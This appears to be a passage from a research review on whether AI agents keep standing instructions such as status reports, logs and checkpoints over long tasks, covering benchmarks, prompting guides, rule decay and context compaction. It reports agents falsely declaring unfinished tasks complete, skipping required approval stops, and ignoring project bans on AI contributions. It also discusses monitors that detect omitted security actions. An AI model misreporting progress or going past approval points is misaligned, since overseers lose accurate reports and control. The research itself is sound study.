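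Models often repeated their errors within a conversation. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 each got every mid-task tag wrong in 67% of the conversations that had at least two such tags. Accuracy also fell during the middle stage. For Claude Sonnet 5, it dropped from 31% in the first fifth of that stage to 5% in the last. The customer could still be satisfied despite the wrong tags. In one conversation, GPT-5.5 solved the problem even though both of its mid-task tags indicated that it was only about to act.

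Ambiguous tag definitions may account for some of the errors. When a customer's phone has several faults, the agent may fix one and then ask about the next. The tag for gathering information is then a defensible choice, although the scoring counts *under way* as correct. Consistent with this, the conversations with no correct mid-task tag were concentrated in tasks with several faults. For GPT-5.5, they made up 41 of 48 conversations in one group of such tasks, compared with 6 of 16 in a group of service problems. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra used the same definitions and chose the intended tag every time.

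GPT-6 Astra had a different problem. It wrapped every reply in JSON, a format for structured data, so the tag no longer came at the end of the message and the original scoring program rejected every reply. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in about a third of its messages. The table counts tags inside the wrapper for both models. GPT-6 Astra's mid-task reports were the most accurate, but a harness that accepted tags only at the end of a message would have received no valid reports from it.

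### Errors at the finish

In OpenAI's four models, accuracy in the middle of the task rose from 6% in the oldest to 100% in the newest, while accuracy after completion fell from 89% to 48%. Like the newest OpenAI model, Claude Opus 5 was more accurate in the middle of the task (95%) than after completion (64%) on the 106 tasks Wang and colleagues used to assess it. When Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-6 Astra gave a wrong tag at the end, the tag always named an earlier stage, so these models understated what they had done.

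Much of this may be reasonable caution. GPT-6 Astra never used the *completed* tag in 42 messages where the fault was gone but the customer hadn't yet confirmed it, or in 18 messages after it transferred a customer to a human colleague, which the benchmark counts as finishing the task. An agent that hasn't heard whether its fix worked, or has handed over an unsolved problem, has some reason to think work remains. Wang and colleagues detected confirmation with a list of keywords, and they don't claim that caution is the cause.

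The late errors also depend on the setting. In the scripted conversations described next, Claude Opus 5 gave a correct report 98.8% of the time once the task was finished. In the migration, an agent that is slow to declare a phase complete would do less harm than one that declares it too soon, unless the harness waits for the declaration before starting the next phase.

### Scripted conversations

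The agent and the customer determine the course of a benchmark conversation, so researchers can't choose when a report falls due. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. Each script tests the model at five points. At each point, the model is given the whole conversation so far, including the assistant's earlier messages, and writes only the next reply. A report is due at four of the points, and at the fifth the model should make a tool call without a report.

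In one example, a user asks an assistant to move a meeting to Friday at 14:00 and then notify all the participants. The tool has just moved the meeting, and the notification is still to come. The assistant should say what comes next and end with the tag for work under way. Wang and colleagues distinguish four ways to fail here:

- *Tool call instead of a report*: the assistant notifies the participants without saying anything.
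- *Omission*: it writes "Next: notify participants" and leaves out the tag.
- *Malformed report*: it writes the right tag without the closing mark that the format requires.
- *Wrong value*: it writes a proper tag that says the task is completed.

Seven models faced each point 20 times in each of two tag formats. The figures are the shares of replies that were correct in every respect:

| Model | Waiting for information | Ready to act | One step done | Finished |
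|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.5% | 18.8% | 15.6% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 75.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 62.5% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7% | 58.2% | 34.5% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 83.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.2% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 54.6% |

Six of the seven models were 29 to 89 percentage points less reliable at reporting before the task was finished than afterwards. GPT-5.5 was the exception, with a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the failures at the two middle points were tool calls or omissions. Mid-task reports were also the weak spot on τ²-bench, but there the models that reported at all mostly wrote wrong values.

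In the tool-call failures, the model had been told to add a tag whenever it wrote a reply based on a tool result, but not on turns with a tool call. A model that goes straight on to notify the participants has written no such reply, so it hasn't broken the reporting rule as worded. It has broken a separate rule in the same prompt, to confirm with the user before any consequential operation, though in the example the user had already asked for both steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of failure borders on a breach of the agent's general policy.

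They also report accuracy among only the replies that contained no tool call, which separates leaving out the report from calling a tool instead of writing it. By that measure, averaged over all versions of the prompt, Qwen3.5-122B was correct 59.5% of the time before the finish and 61.3% after it, so nearly all of its decline came from calling a tool when it should have written the report. Qwen3.5-35B still rose from 14.3% to 97.7%, so even when it called no tool, it usually left out the report until the work was over.

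StageIF's ban on tags in tool-call turns also ruled out the easiest way to report, which is to write a line of text and request the next tool in the same reply. The model had to end its turn to report. The migration team's instruction to send a report after each phase is clearer about when the report is due, and it lets the agent keep working after sending it. The scores in the table therefore probably understate how reliably an agent would report during the migration, at least where the model failed by calling a tool.

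Models also reported when nothing was due. When the user only said thank you after a finished task, nine models added another tag to between 63% and 100% of their replies. They almost never added one when the user had given the go-ahead and they should have called a tool. A repeated "completed" does little harm for most teams, but the pattern suggests that the models tied the tag to the end of a task more than to the condition in the instruction.

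The drop before the finish also appeared when the researchers translated the scripts from Chinese to English. Across nine models, accuracy before the finish ranged from 24% to 82%. The gap was smaller in some models they tested later, at 6.8 points for Claude Opus 5 and 19.3 points for GLM-5.3.

### Explanations for the gap

In StageIF, the last report is the farthest from the instruction, yet no model scored lowest there, and six of the seven did far better there than at the two middle points. The scripted results therefore can't be explained by the instruction's influence fading with distance alone, as Panavas and colleagues suggested for HANDBOOK.md, because that would make the last report the worst. Fading could still explain the τ²-bench results, where tags became less accurate through the middle stage, although the tasks also became more complicated as they went on.

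Not knowing which stage they had reached can't explain most of the reports the models missed. Wang and colleagues tested this by stating the correct stage in the prompt. For the six models with a clear gap, this closed no more than a sixth of it, even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval. When they replaced the four stages with a single fixed tag, which required no judgement, most models did worse.

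Not knowing the stage of the work may still explain wrong reports. In a follow-up, the researchers took replies that lacked a tag and asked the model for the stage in a separate request. It answered correctly 98% of the time, though the correct answer was the same in every case, which weakens the evidence. They then asked the same question of six models that had already declared an unfinished task complete, and all 820 answers repeated the error. When they removed the earlier false tag from the conversation, no model answered correctly more than 0.6% of the time. Asking an agent for a missing report can therefore recover it, but asking again about a false report may not correct it.

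To check whether the models could produce the required format at all, the researchers compared three duties on identical conversations, with nine models:

| Duty | All points where it was due | At the finish |
|---|---|---|
| A tag on the final reply only | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| A plain sentence stating whether the task is finished | 43.7% | 100.0% |
| A stage tag | 57.4% | 97.8% |

Before the finish, the models wrote the stage tag correctly only 43.7% of the time, and the figure for the plain sentence works out to about 25%. An inability to produce the format doesn't explain these failures in the middle, because the models could write all three and did worst on the plain sentence, which needed no special format. The JSON version of the tag probably does explain the low scores at the finish in the StageIF results above. In the English scripts, which used only the other version, eight of nine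 models were correct at least 92% of the time at the finish.

The models did worse when a report interrupted unfinished work. The 99% for the final tag doesn't show that agents handle one-off duties well and recurring duties badly, because the tag was due only at the finish, where the recurring duties scored just as well. The comparison is weak evidence on whether repetition itself makes a duty harder, since each reply started from a fresh script and no model had to make the same report dozens of times.

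A reminder helped only slightly. The researchers placed it at the very end of the prompt, immediately before the model's reply. At the points where the model was ready to act or had done one step, the seven models' replies changed as follows:

| Outcome | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Correct report | 11.4% | 14.0% |
| Report omitted | 25.4% | 16.6% |
| Tool call instead of a report | 48.1% | 49.7% |
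| Malformed report | 10.7% | 14.4% |

Omissions fell by nearly nine percentage points, but correct reports rose by less than three, and many of the other new reports were malformed. Across all five points, the largest gain for any model was 9.3 percentage points, and one model did 3.7 percentage points worse. These results are consistent with the small effect Mittal found when testing the closing reminder on its own.

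The reminder's wording limits what we can conclude from this result. The instruction was to add the tag if the model replied in words, and not to add one to a tool call. It did not include reporting before acting, so it was very unlikely to reduce the tool calls that made up the largest group of failures. These experiments did not test a message such as "send the phase report before your next change".

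Switching reasoning on didn't close the gap either. In the four models where the researchers could verify the setting, it changed accuracy before the finish by −12.5 to +7.5 points, while the gaps were 52 to 88 points. One model omitted fewer reports and made more tool calls in their place. But the reasoning averaged only 114 to 218 characters, a sentence or two, so the result is weak evidence about models that think at length before each step.

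Taking away the next action changed the reporting rate most. In one version of the task, the researchers withdrew the tool for the remaining step and said that another system would handle it. Across nine models, the share of replies that included a report rose from 30.7% to 75.8%. But the share that falsely declared the task complete also rose, from 6.2% to 64.4%, even though the same amount of work remained unfinished. Some models may have taken *completed* to mean that nothing was left for them to do.

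In a follow-up that tested these changes separately, withdrawing the tool was the only one that didn't lower the share of correct reports in any of the eight models. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 18.7 percentage points. Part of the gain is expected, because a model can't call a tool that isn't there. Still, the result fits the researchers' tentative interpretation that reporting competes with continuing the work. If that is right, the migration agent should be most likely to skip a phase report when it already knows what to change next.

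### What reporting costs the primary task

Wang and colleagues tested whether asking for reports lowers task completion. They had eight models carry out the scripted tasks from start to finish with real tools, and checked whether both steps had been done. In the *marker* configuration, the model had to tag its replies, and the harness ended the session if a reply lacked a tag or declared completion. In the other configuration, the model received no reporting instructions, and a reply without a tool call passed control back to the user. The models completed 40.8% of tasks in the marker configuration and 53.8% in the other, a difference of 13.0 points with a confidence interval from 7 to 19.

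The researchers caution against attributing this to the reporting itself. The two configurations differed in both their instructions and their rule for ending a session, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The rule was harsh, ending 22.7% of the marker sessions because a tag was missing, while only 1.6% ended on a false claim of completion.

The average also depends heavily on one model. Qwen3.5-35B completed 2 of its 72 tasks in the marker configuration and 51 in the other, because the harness ended 69 of its sessions over a missing tag. Without Qwen3.5-35B, the difference for the remaining seven models shrinks to about 5 points, and Qwen3.5-122B's completion rate was 25 points higher with the marker. The safest lesson is that a harness shouldn't end a job because a report is missing.

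In a separate comparison, the researchers tested the effect of the reporting instruction more directly. They ran nine models on the same scripts with and without the paragraph about tags, and checked whether each written reply still contained what the user needed. Six models showed no clear difference, two did better with the instruction, and one did 6.5 points worse. Mittal found that format rules lowered accuracy on added problems, but those problems were harder than writing a short customer message.

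The instruction also made two models less likely to reply when they should. These models already tended to act instead, and wrote a reply at only about half of the points before the finish where one was due. Adding the reporting duty lowered those shares by another 16 and 10 percentage points, while the other models were mostly unaffected. The drop is odd because the extra instruction concerned what to put in a reply. Perhaps calling a tool lets a model avoid writing a tag, but the experiment doesn't show the cause.

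Besides ending sessions too readily, agents can stall them by writing a message when they should act. This happened in 45.5% of sessions in the configuration without tags, and it left a simulated user with nothing to add. The researchers also had the harness check the environment's state for remaining work and, if there was any, tell the agent to continue. Agents then completed 81.1% of tasks when the harness's message also allowed them to fill in missing details with defaults, and 40.8% when it didn't. Agents can therefore fail by sending a message as well as by not sending one, and the harness's reply can matter more than whether the agent had to report.

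### Step headers in coding sessions

Programmers sometimes ask a coding agent to work through numbered steps, announce each one and stop for approval at set points. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 16 such jobs, based on interviews with programmers and records of real use. A second model played the user twice per job, once in a neutral mood and once in a bad one, giving 32 sessions per agent. Programs checked the results where possible, and GPT-5.4 wrote reviews of the full sessions.

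The published review of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is the most detailed. In at least 15 of the 32 sessions, the agent skipped or merged steps, edited files before approval, or continued past a required stop. In one session, it jumped from step 2 to step 8. In at least 14, it broke the formatting rules for replies, most notably by leaving out the header "STARTING STEP N". In at least 9, its early survey of the code or its summaries were incomplete; for example, a final summary left out the number of changed files. The agent still passed the programs' checks in 23 sessions.

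These headers resemble the migration's phase reports more closely than the tags in StageIF do. They recur, mark a boundary in the agent's own work, and aren't needed for the code to be correct. The agent was also exchanging messages with a user between steps, which made reporting easier by giving it natural pauses. An agent that works alone for eight hours has fewer of these.

The counts are rough because one model wrote the reviews and then summarised them, and Podivilov and colleagues haven't published a study of how well it agrees with human reviewers. Their scores for following instructions ranged from 75 out of 100 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 33 for Kimi K2.6. These scores combine step headers with other requirements, such as leaving certain files alone, so they don't measure how often the agents wrote the headers. A fault at the provider also badly affected Kimi's runs.

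Podivilov and colleagues claim that DeepSeek V4 Pro kept to the required steps, pauses and formats significantly better than DeepSeek V4 Flash, and that Flash got more work done by being looser about them, but the comparison report they reproduce doesn't support this. The difference in instruction-following was close to zero (p = 0.855), and Flash did slightly better on step order and message format. Across 15 combinations of model and harness, the agents that followed instructions better also tended to produce better results (correlation 0.89). The same model judged both qualities, which probably inflates the correlation, but nothing here suggests that announcing the steps made the code worse.

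### What developers advise

OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* tells developers building their own harnesses to remove all requests for plans or status updates during the work, because these can make the model "stop abruptly before the rollout is complete". The model probably stops because a message without a tool call ends the loop.

Later in the same guide, OpenAI says almost the opposite. It says that the system generated the updates in earlier Codex models, so asking for them in the prompt was a bad idea, but developers can request them from GPT-5.3-Codex on. It describes a target of one update every 1 to 3 steps, and at least one in every 6 steps or 10 tool calls. It also provides a field that labels each message as commentary or a final answer, so that the harness can distinguish a progress report from the end of the work. The harness has to send these labels back with the conversation,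 and OpenAI warns that the model may perform much worse if it doesn't. The blanket advice to remove requests for updates seems to date from the earlier models.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* no longer warns against status updates. Its sample prompts instead tell the model not to end its turn while it could still take an authorised next step, and to write a final answer that makes sense on its own, since the application hides the earlier updates once that answer appears. A team that relied on those updates as its record of the migration would have to store them somewhere else.

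Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes the opposite problem, in which the model writes fewer updates than its predecessor during long series of tool calls, especially at higher reasoning effort, and users may see nothing for minutes at a time. The guide recommends that developers first check that their software displays updates, because the default setting returns them empty. They should then delete old instructions to save findings for the final response, and only after that ask for updates explicitly.

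A report can be missing from the user's screen because the agent never wrote it or because the harness never showed it, so anyone measuring this duty needs the full transcript to tell which happened. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 still sometimes writes few updates during long runs and may begin without saying what it is about to do. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which notes this behavior, recommends asking for an opening line and regular updates.

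These guides describe tendencies without giving rates, so the migration team can't use them to predict how many of its 5 reports will arrive. They do suggest that silence in the middle of a run is partly a default, which developers can change with a clear request as long as the harness doesn't treat the resulting message as the end of the job. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* also suggests having the harness check on long runs, for example through scheduled jobs. Like a hook, this would take the duty away from the agent.

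## Whether duties or prohibitions fade first

Experiments have given conflicting results about which standing instructions a model drops first. In StageIF, Wang and colleagues found that reports were most reliable once the task was over. In Mittal's tests, added work reduced compliance most for rules that required something at the end of a reply, and barely reduced it for prohibitions. Gamage reports the opposite pattern for long conversations in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), where compliance with prohibitions fell and compliance with duties persisted. In the main example, one model's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, while it put a required incident number in every report.

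Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "end". StageIF's last report is a short message at the end of a task, while Mittal's closing phrase comes at the end of a long piece of writing. A model could easily do well on one and badly on the other. Gamage's result is harder to reconcile with Mittal's because both studies tested bans on formatting and on particular words.

### Eight rules in one conversation

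Gamage gave 12 models the same scripted job of helping to find out why a web application had lost its connection to a cache. The model could read files, run commands and search logs, and the results were prepared in advance. On the second turn, the user had it read a policy file containing three duties and five prohibitions. The user then asked a few specific questions and repeated a generic request to continue the investigation. On turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and text-matching programs checked that report against all eight rules. Each combination of model, conversation length and set-up had about 30 trials, 4,416 in total.

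In the plain set-up, the model had only the three tools it needed. A second set-up added definitions of 20 irrelevant cloud tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. Two of the models were also tested in a control set-up, which instead added 20 definitions of neutral monitoring tools of similar length.

Results for each rule exist for only four models, which account for about a third of the trials. Gemma 4 31B followed every rule at every length in the plain set-up. These are the other three models' compliance rates in that set-up, at turn 5 and turn 25:

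| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Duty:* begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| *Duty:* include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| *Duty:* end with an audit marker | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| *Prohibition:* no bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| *Prohibition:* no code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
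| *Prohibition:* no headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| *Prohibition:* no first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| *Prohibition:* no "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

Among the prohibitions, only the ban on bullet points had a large drop in compliance in more than one model. Mistral also began to use code blocks, but the other prohibitions mostly held. The duties didn't all persist either, since Qwen omitted the audit marker from more than half of its reports at every length.

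With all rules weighted equally, Mistral's compliance with prohibitions fell from 95% to 71%, while its compliance with duties stayed at 100%. Qwen's compliance fell from 92% to 79% for prohibitions and from 82% to 78% for duties, so the two ended about level. Nemotron ended with higher compliance for duties mainly because it rose from 46% to 96%, while its compliance with prohibitions slipped from 95% to 91%. The data therefore support a claim about bullet points much better than a claim about prohibitions in general.

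These results also fit Mittal's better than Gamage's title suggests. At turn 25, the marker at the end of the report was the least reliable duty in both Nemotron and Qwen, and the ban on "however" was followed about as reliably as Mittal's bans on particular words.

Gamage chose formatting rules because safety training doesn't cover them and a program can check them exactly. They stand in for rules such as never disclosing a password, but Gamage acknowledges that nobody has shown that the two kinds of rule decay at the same rate. A model trained not to leak passwords doesn't depend on the policy file alone to follow that rule. The bullet-point check is also crude, because it counts any line that starts with a hyphen or an asterisk and then a space. That would include some lines quoted from the configuration files the user had asked about. The abstract claims that restating the rules in time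 restores compliance, but the paper reports no experiment that tested this.

### Distance from the instruction

Gamage's explanation is that the model gives the policy file less attention as text accumulates after it, so the file loses influence. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, a 2024 paper on chatbots that stray from their system prompts, had already suggested that a prompt loses its effect as attention to the opening tokens fades. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites that paper as evidence of substantial drift within eight rounds of conversation, and a more recent study as evidence of a decline with length in several kinds of model.

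Distance alone can't explain which of Gamage's rules failed. All eight were in the same file, so they were equally far from the final report, yet Mistral followed some perfectly and broke others most of the time. The StageIF results also support this. Distance may still weaken every rule a little, but something else would then determine which rule fails first. A weakened rule might still keep out "however" but fail to keep bullet points out of a technical report.

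The control with neutral tools also suggests that the content of the added text matters more than its length, at least in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Adding the cloud tools raised the share of trials with a broken rule by about 13 percentage points in Gemini and 7 in Llama. The neutral definitions were somewhat longer, but they accounted for only 38% of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama. Results for individual rules are not available for either model.

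In Mistral, the cloud tools lowered compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50% at turn 5 but didn't lower it from turn 10 on. In Qwen, they lowered it at every length, including from 60% to 10% at turn 5. Across all the models, Gamage found that the number of tokens predicted failures and the number of turns did not. But the cloud tools made prompts much longer, so this analysis can't separate the effect of length from that of content. Gamage had no access to the models' attention weights and describes the attention account as a hypothesis.

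### A duty as its own example

Gamage also considers a competing explanation, that the model may be copying its own earlier replies. A model that has begun ten replies with "STATUS:" can continue the pattern because those replies are in its prompt, even if the policy file has little influence. Avoiding bullet points leaves no such distinctive phrase to copy, but a single reply that uses them leaves an example of breaking the rule.

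Other research supports the premise that models copy their own earlier behavior. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents attend strongly to their own earlier responses and imitate them as if they were demonstrations. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* that after an agent correctly acted on an item whose restriction had been lifted, it was more likely to act on a similar item that was still restricted. When the researchers edited the earlier decision in the transcript, the later decision tended to change with it, so the agents were partly repeating the earlier decision instead of checking the new item's status.

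Mistakes can spread in the same way. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model made fewer errors on a long series of simple steps when its prompt included only the most recent steps, which limited how many of its own past errors it could see. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the 2025 paper found this effect in models of every size tested, but not when the models reasoned before answering. The strongest current agents reason this way, so they may copy their own earlier behavior less than the models in these experiments.

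Nemotron's results fit this explanation well. The model included the incident number in 37% of reports at turn 5 and in all of them at turn 25, as one would expect if each compliant reply made the next more likely. Gamage argues against copying on the grounds that it would have made compliance high from turn 5. But the model read the policy on turn 2, so by turn 5 it had written very few replies that it could copy, and copying would therefore produce low compliance at first and higher compliance later.

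Qwen's audit marker is less informative. Compliance could stay low because Qwen is copying its earlier replies, most of which lacked the marker. Copying is therefore compatible with both a duty that takes hold and one that never does. The marker appears at the end of every reply that complies, so Gamage is mistaken in suggesting that it differs from the other duties because it leaves no visible trace.

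Copying also isn't enough to sustain a rule indefinitely. In *SEQUOR*, a single rule applied to every reply for 50 turns, so each reply that followed it could serve as an example for later ones. Average accuracy still fell by 26% between the first turn and the last, though the drop for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was at most about 12%. The rules included both duties, such as being snarky, and prohibitions, such as avoiding pronouns, and the published results don't separate the two.

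Gamage proposes testing a model by giving it a long conversation in which every earlier reply follows all the rules, then asking for the report. If bullet points still appeared more often after longer conversations, the model's own earlier violations couldn't be the reason.

### Opportunities and habits

Mittal and Gamage both point out that a prohibition applies throughout a reply. Mittal thinks this keeps the rule active, while Gamage argues that the model has to suppress its usual behaviour repeatedly, which makes failure more likely. The fact that a rule applies continuously can't alone explain both results.

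The comparison depends on how many opportunities the model had to fail. Suppose a report has *n* places where a bulleted list would be natural, and the model starts one at each place with probability *q*. It then obeys the rule against bulleted lists with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. If later reports had 3.5 times as many such places, compliance would fall from 73% to about 33% with *q* unchanged, because 0.73^3.5 ≈ 0.33. An incident number, by contrast, needs to appear only once, however long the report is.

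The model's later reports in Gamage's experiment could well have been longer, because it had more findings to summarise. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't adjust for length. A fairer experiment would require a report of fixed length with a fixed set of facts at every turn.

Rules are probably also harder to follow when they oppose a strong habit. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) argues that a negative instruction fails when the pull towards the natural wording is stronger than the instruction, and that naming the forbidden thing sometimes makes it more likely. Bullet points and code blocks are common in technical reports, but a writer can fairly easily avoid "however". This would explain why Mistral broke the two bans it did. It would also explain why rules in *SEQUOR* faded so widely, since it includes only rules that models usually broke unless told to follow them.

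A prohibition is especially hard to follow when it forbids the primary task. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four coding agents 106 programming problems from open-source projects with rules about AI contributions. Some projects required contributors to disclose that they had used AI or to run certain checks. Others banned AI contributions, so the agent should have declined the job.

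Without help, the agents disclosed their involvement in 17% to 40% of runs and ran a required check in 4% to 92%, depending on the model. None declined because of a ban. The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 3.5% of runs where the harness hadn't already loaded it, so these failures weren't caused by rules fading. After one message naming the broken rule, they disclosed their involvement in 55% to 97% of runs and ran the check in 90% to 100%, but they withdrew in at most 23% of the runs under a ban.

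Adding a line of disclosure barely interferes with the agent's task, while obeying the ban means abandoning what the user asked for. The migration team's duties are more like the disclosure, since logging a change doesn't prevent the agent from making the next one. How much they interfere with the primary task is a better guide to whether the agent will follow them than whether they are worded as commands or prohibitions.

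### Duties that come up only now and then

Every duty in Gamage's study applied to every reply. Many duties people give agents apply only some of the time, so the agent probably has fewer earlier examples of its own compliance to copy. This is an inference from the evidence on copying, since no experiment discussed so far tests it directly.

If the migration takes 600 calls to the model and the agent saves all 16 checkpoints, it saves only about once every 37 calls, so nearly all its recent actions are work without saving. Log entries are also intermittent, but each one follows a schema change. By the thirtieth change, the history contains 29 examples of making a change and then logging it. Checkpoints don't follow a comparable visible event, and the phase reports provide at most four earlier examples, hours apart. Copying earlier behavior should therefore help the agent maintain the log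 more than the checkpoints or phase reports.

It could also undermine the log. Once the agent makes a schema change without logging it, the history contains an example of skipping the entry, which could lead the agent to skip later entries too. If the duty were conditional, with entries required only for changes that affect customer records, the agent might also correctly skip one change and then skip a similar one that it should have logged, much as Tian and colleagues' agents carried a decision over from one item to the next.

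To test this, researchers could give an agent a job of 200 similar steps and compare three versions of one duty:

- Write a log line after every step.
- Write one after every tenth step.
- Write one whenever the tool's result says that the step changed a customer record, which happens on a tenth of the steps at irregular intervals.

The researchers would score all three versions at the same steps, where each version requires a line and the instruction is equally far back in the prompt. If distance is the main problem, the three hit rates should fall at a similar pace. If copying matters, the hit rate for the every-step duty should fall the least.

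That comparison alone wouldn't be enough, because counting to ten and noticing a condition are also harder than acting every time. The researchers would also have to stop some runs just before a scored step and edit the history, removing earlier log lines in some copies and restoring missing ones in others. If copying earlier lines helps the agent carry out the duty, removing them should lower the hit rate at the next step, and restoring them should raise it. The effect should be largest for the every-step version, which has the most examples to remove.

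### Omissions that leave no trace

A missing action is harder to notice than a bullet point in a report, because the reader has to know what should have happened. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied omissions that affect security. They use "obligation" for an action that safety required and the agent hadn't performed. In one case, an agent added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The feature passed its tests, but the agent hadn't made the server reject expired sessions, so a login cookie would keep working after it should have expired.

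They first examined how often omissions made agents' work unsafe, using an existing set of programming tasks with separate tests for function and security. They included only runs that had passed the functional tests, and had GPT-5.6 Sol read each insecure run to decide what had gone wrong. These are shares of all the included runs:

| Model | Failed the security tests | Involved a forbidden action | Involved an omitted action |
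|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 80.8% | 30.0% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 33.5% | 45.6% |

In some runs, the agent both neglected a duty and took a forbidden action. A monitor that caught every forbidden action by GLM-5.3 would still miss about 51 of every 81 insecure runs.

The split between omissions and forbidden acts depends on how the labelling model described each fault. An insecure login can count as omitting a check or as writing unsafe code, just as the same rule can be written as a duty or a prohibition. The figures are therefore better evidence that agents often leave security work undone than that omissions are nearly twice as common as forbidden acts.

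Most of these obligations were also implied by the task. Nobody told the agent to reject expired sessions, so it may not have known that it should, and its failure doesn't show that it forgot an instruction. Clean-up duties that an agent creates by its own actions are more like standing obligations. For example, an agent that decrypts a backup to work on it should delete the readable copy afterwards.

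Feng and colleagues then built ObligationBench to test whether a second model, acting as a monitor, could find such omissions. It contains 240 transcripts of real agent runs on programming and command-line tasks. Half contain one to five omissions, 339 in total, and half contain none. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the initial labels, which two experienced engineers checked and corrected. The monitor reads the task and the whole transcript, then lists what the agent still needs to do.

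| Monitor | Omissions found | Listed omissions that were real | Complete and correct lists | False alarms on clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0% | 73.5% | 9.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 86.6% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 15.3% | 51.5% | 0.8% | 26.7% |
| ObligationGuard | 57.5% | 83.0% | 21.7% | 10.8% |

The best existing monitor found fewer than half of the omissions. Three models built specifically as safety monitors found at most 5.6%, probably because their training concentrated on forbidden content and actions. ObligationGuard is a small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on 40,000 artificial transcripts, each written to leave a known set of actions undone. It found more omissions than any of the 14 others tested and raised fewer false alarms than the large models that came closest to it.

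Older omissions seemed harder to find. Across five large models, the share of omissions found was 43% when at most four actions followed the creation of the earliest obligation, and 25% when more than sixteen did. The share also fell from 58% in transcripts with one omission to 24% in those with five. The effects of age and number are hard to separate because Feng and colleagues measured distance from the earliest obligation, and a transcript with five obligations is likely to have at least one that arose early.

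The monitor's lists also helped an agent repair its work. Feng and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B attempt 186 of the programming tasks, and intervened once, when it first tried to finish. With no intervention, 6.5% of its solutions passed both the functional and the security tests. This rose to 8.1% when the agent was asked to recheck for security problems, 12.4% when it was given a list from Claude Opus 4.8, and 15.1% when it was given a list from ObligationGuard. The share of solutions that worked hardly changed, so most of the gain came from securing code that already worked. With ObligationGuard's list, 28 of 50 working solutions were secure, compared with 12 of 51 with no intervention.

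The difference between the two monitors' lists is only five tasks and could be chance. The gain over the general reminder is larger, at 13 tasks, which suggests that naming the missing action helps more than asking the agent to look again. But the timing suits some duties better than others. At the end of the migration, a monitor could still get the agent to delete a password it had left in a file or back-fill the log, but it would be too late for a missed checkpoint.

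## What happens to standing instructions when the context is summarised

In most of the experiments so far, the instruction was still in the prompt when the agent failed to follow it. On a long job, the instruction can also be lost through compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. The agent can then stop performing a duty it had never missed.

### One compaction, step by step

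The harness compacts the context when the window fills past a threshold. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives 95% of the window as an example, and the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models uses 90% by default, according to the institute's *Compaction*. To compact the context, the harness has a model, usually the agent's own, summarise the work. The prompt that Codex uses for this, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), calls for progress and decisions, "constraints, or user preferences", the remaining steps and any data needed to continue. The harness then replaces the old messages with the summary. From then on, the agent sees only the summary, whatever comes after it, and any text that the harness keeps separately.

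Suppose the context window fills four hours and ten minutes into the migration, after the 22nd of the 40 schema changes. So far the agent has done everything the team asked, with 22 log entries, 8 checkpoints and 2 phase reports. Its summary covers the new structure, the finished changes, the scripts it was using and the next table to change, but doesn't mention the log, the checkpoints or the reports. The harness then deletes everything else, including the team's original message.

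The agent can recover most of what it needs for the migration itself. The finished changes are in the database, the scripts are on disk, and a query or a failed test will expose many of the summary's mistakes. But the three duties were only in the deleted message. When the next checkpoint is due at four and a half hours, the agent has no reminder to save it, and the 23rd change works just as well without a log entry. The agent could miss all 18 log entries, 8 checkpoints and 3 reports still to come, so even if it had a perfect record before the summary, it could end with a hit rate of 52%.

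Some traces of the duties may survive in the project folder. If the agent opens it, it may find a log with 22 entries and eight checkpoints saved half an hour apart, and work out that it should continue both. The phase reports were messages, so they leave no trace there. Compaction also deletes from the context the 22 examples of making a change and then logging it. If agents keep up a duty partly by copying their own earlier behaviour, as the last section suggested, they lose those examples as well as the instruction.

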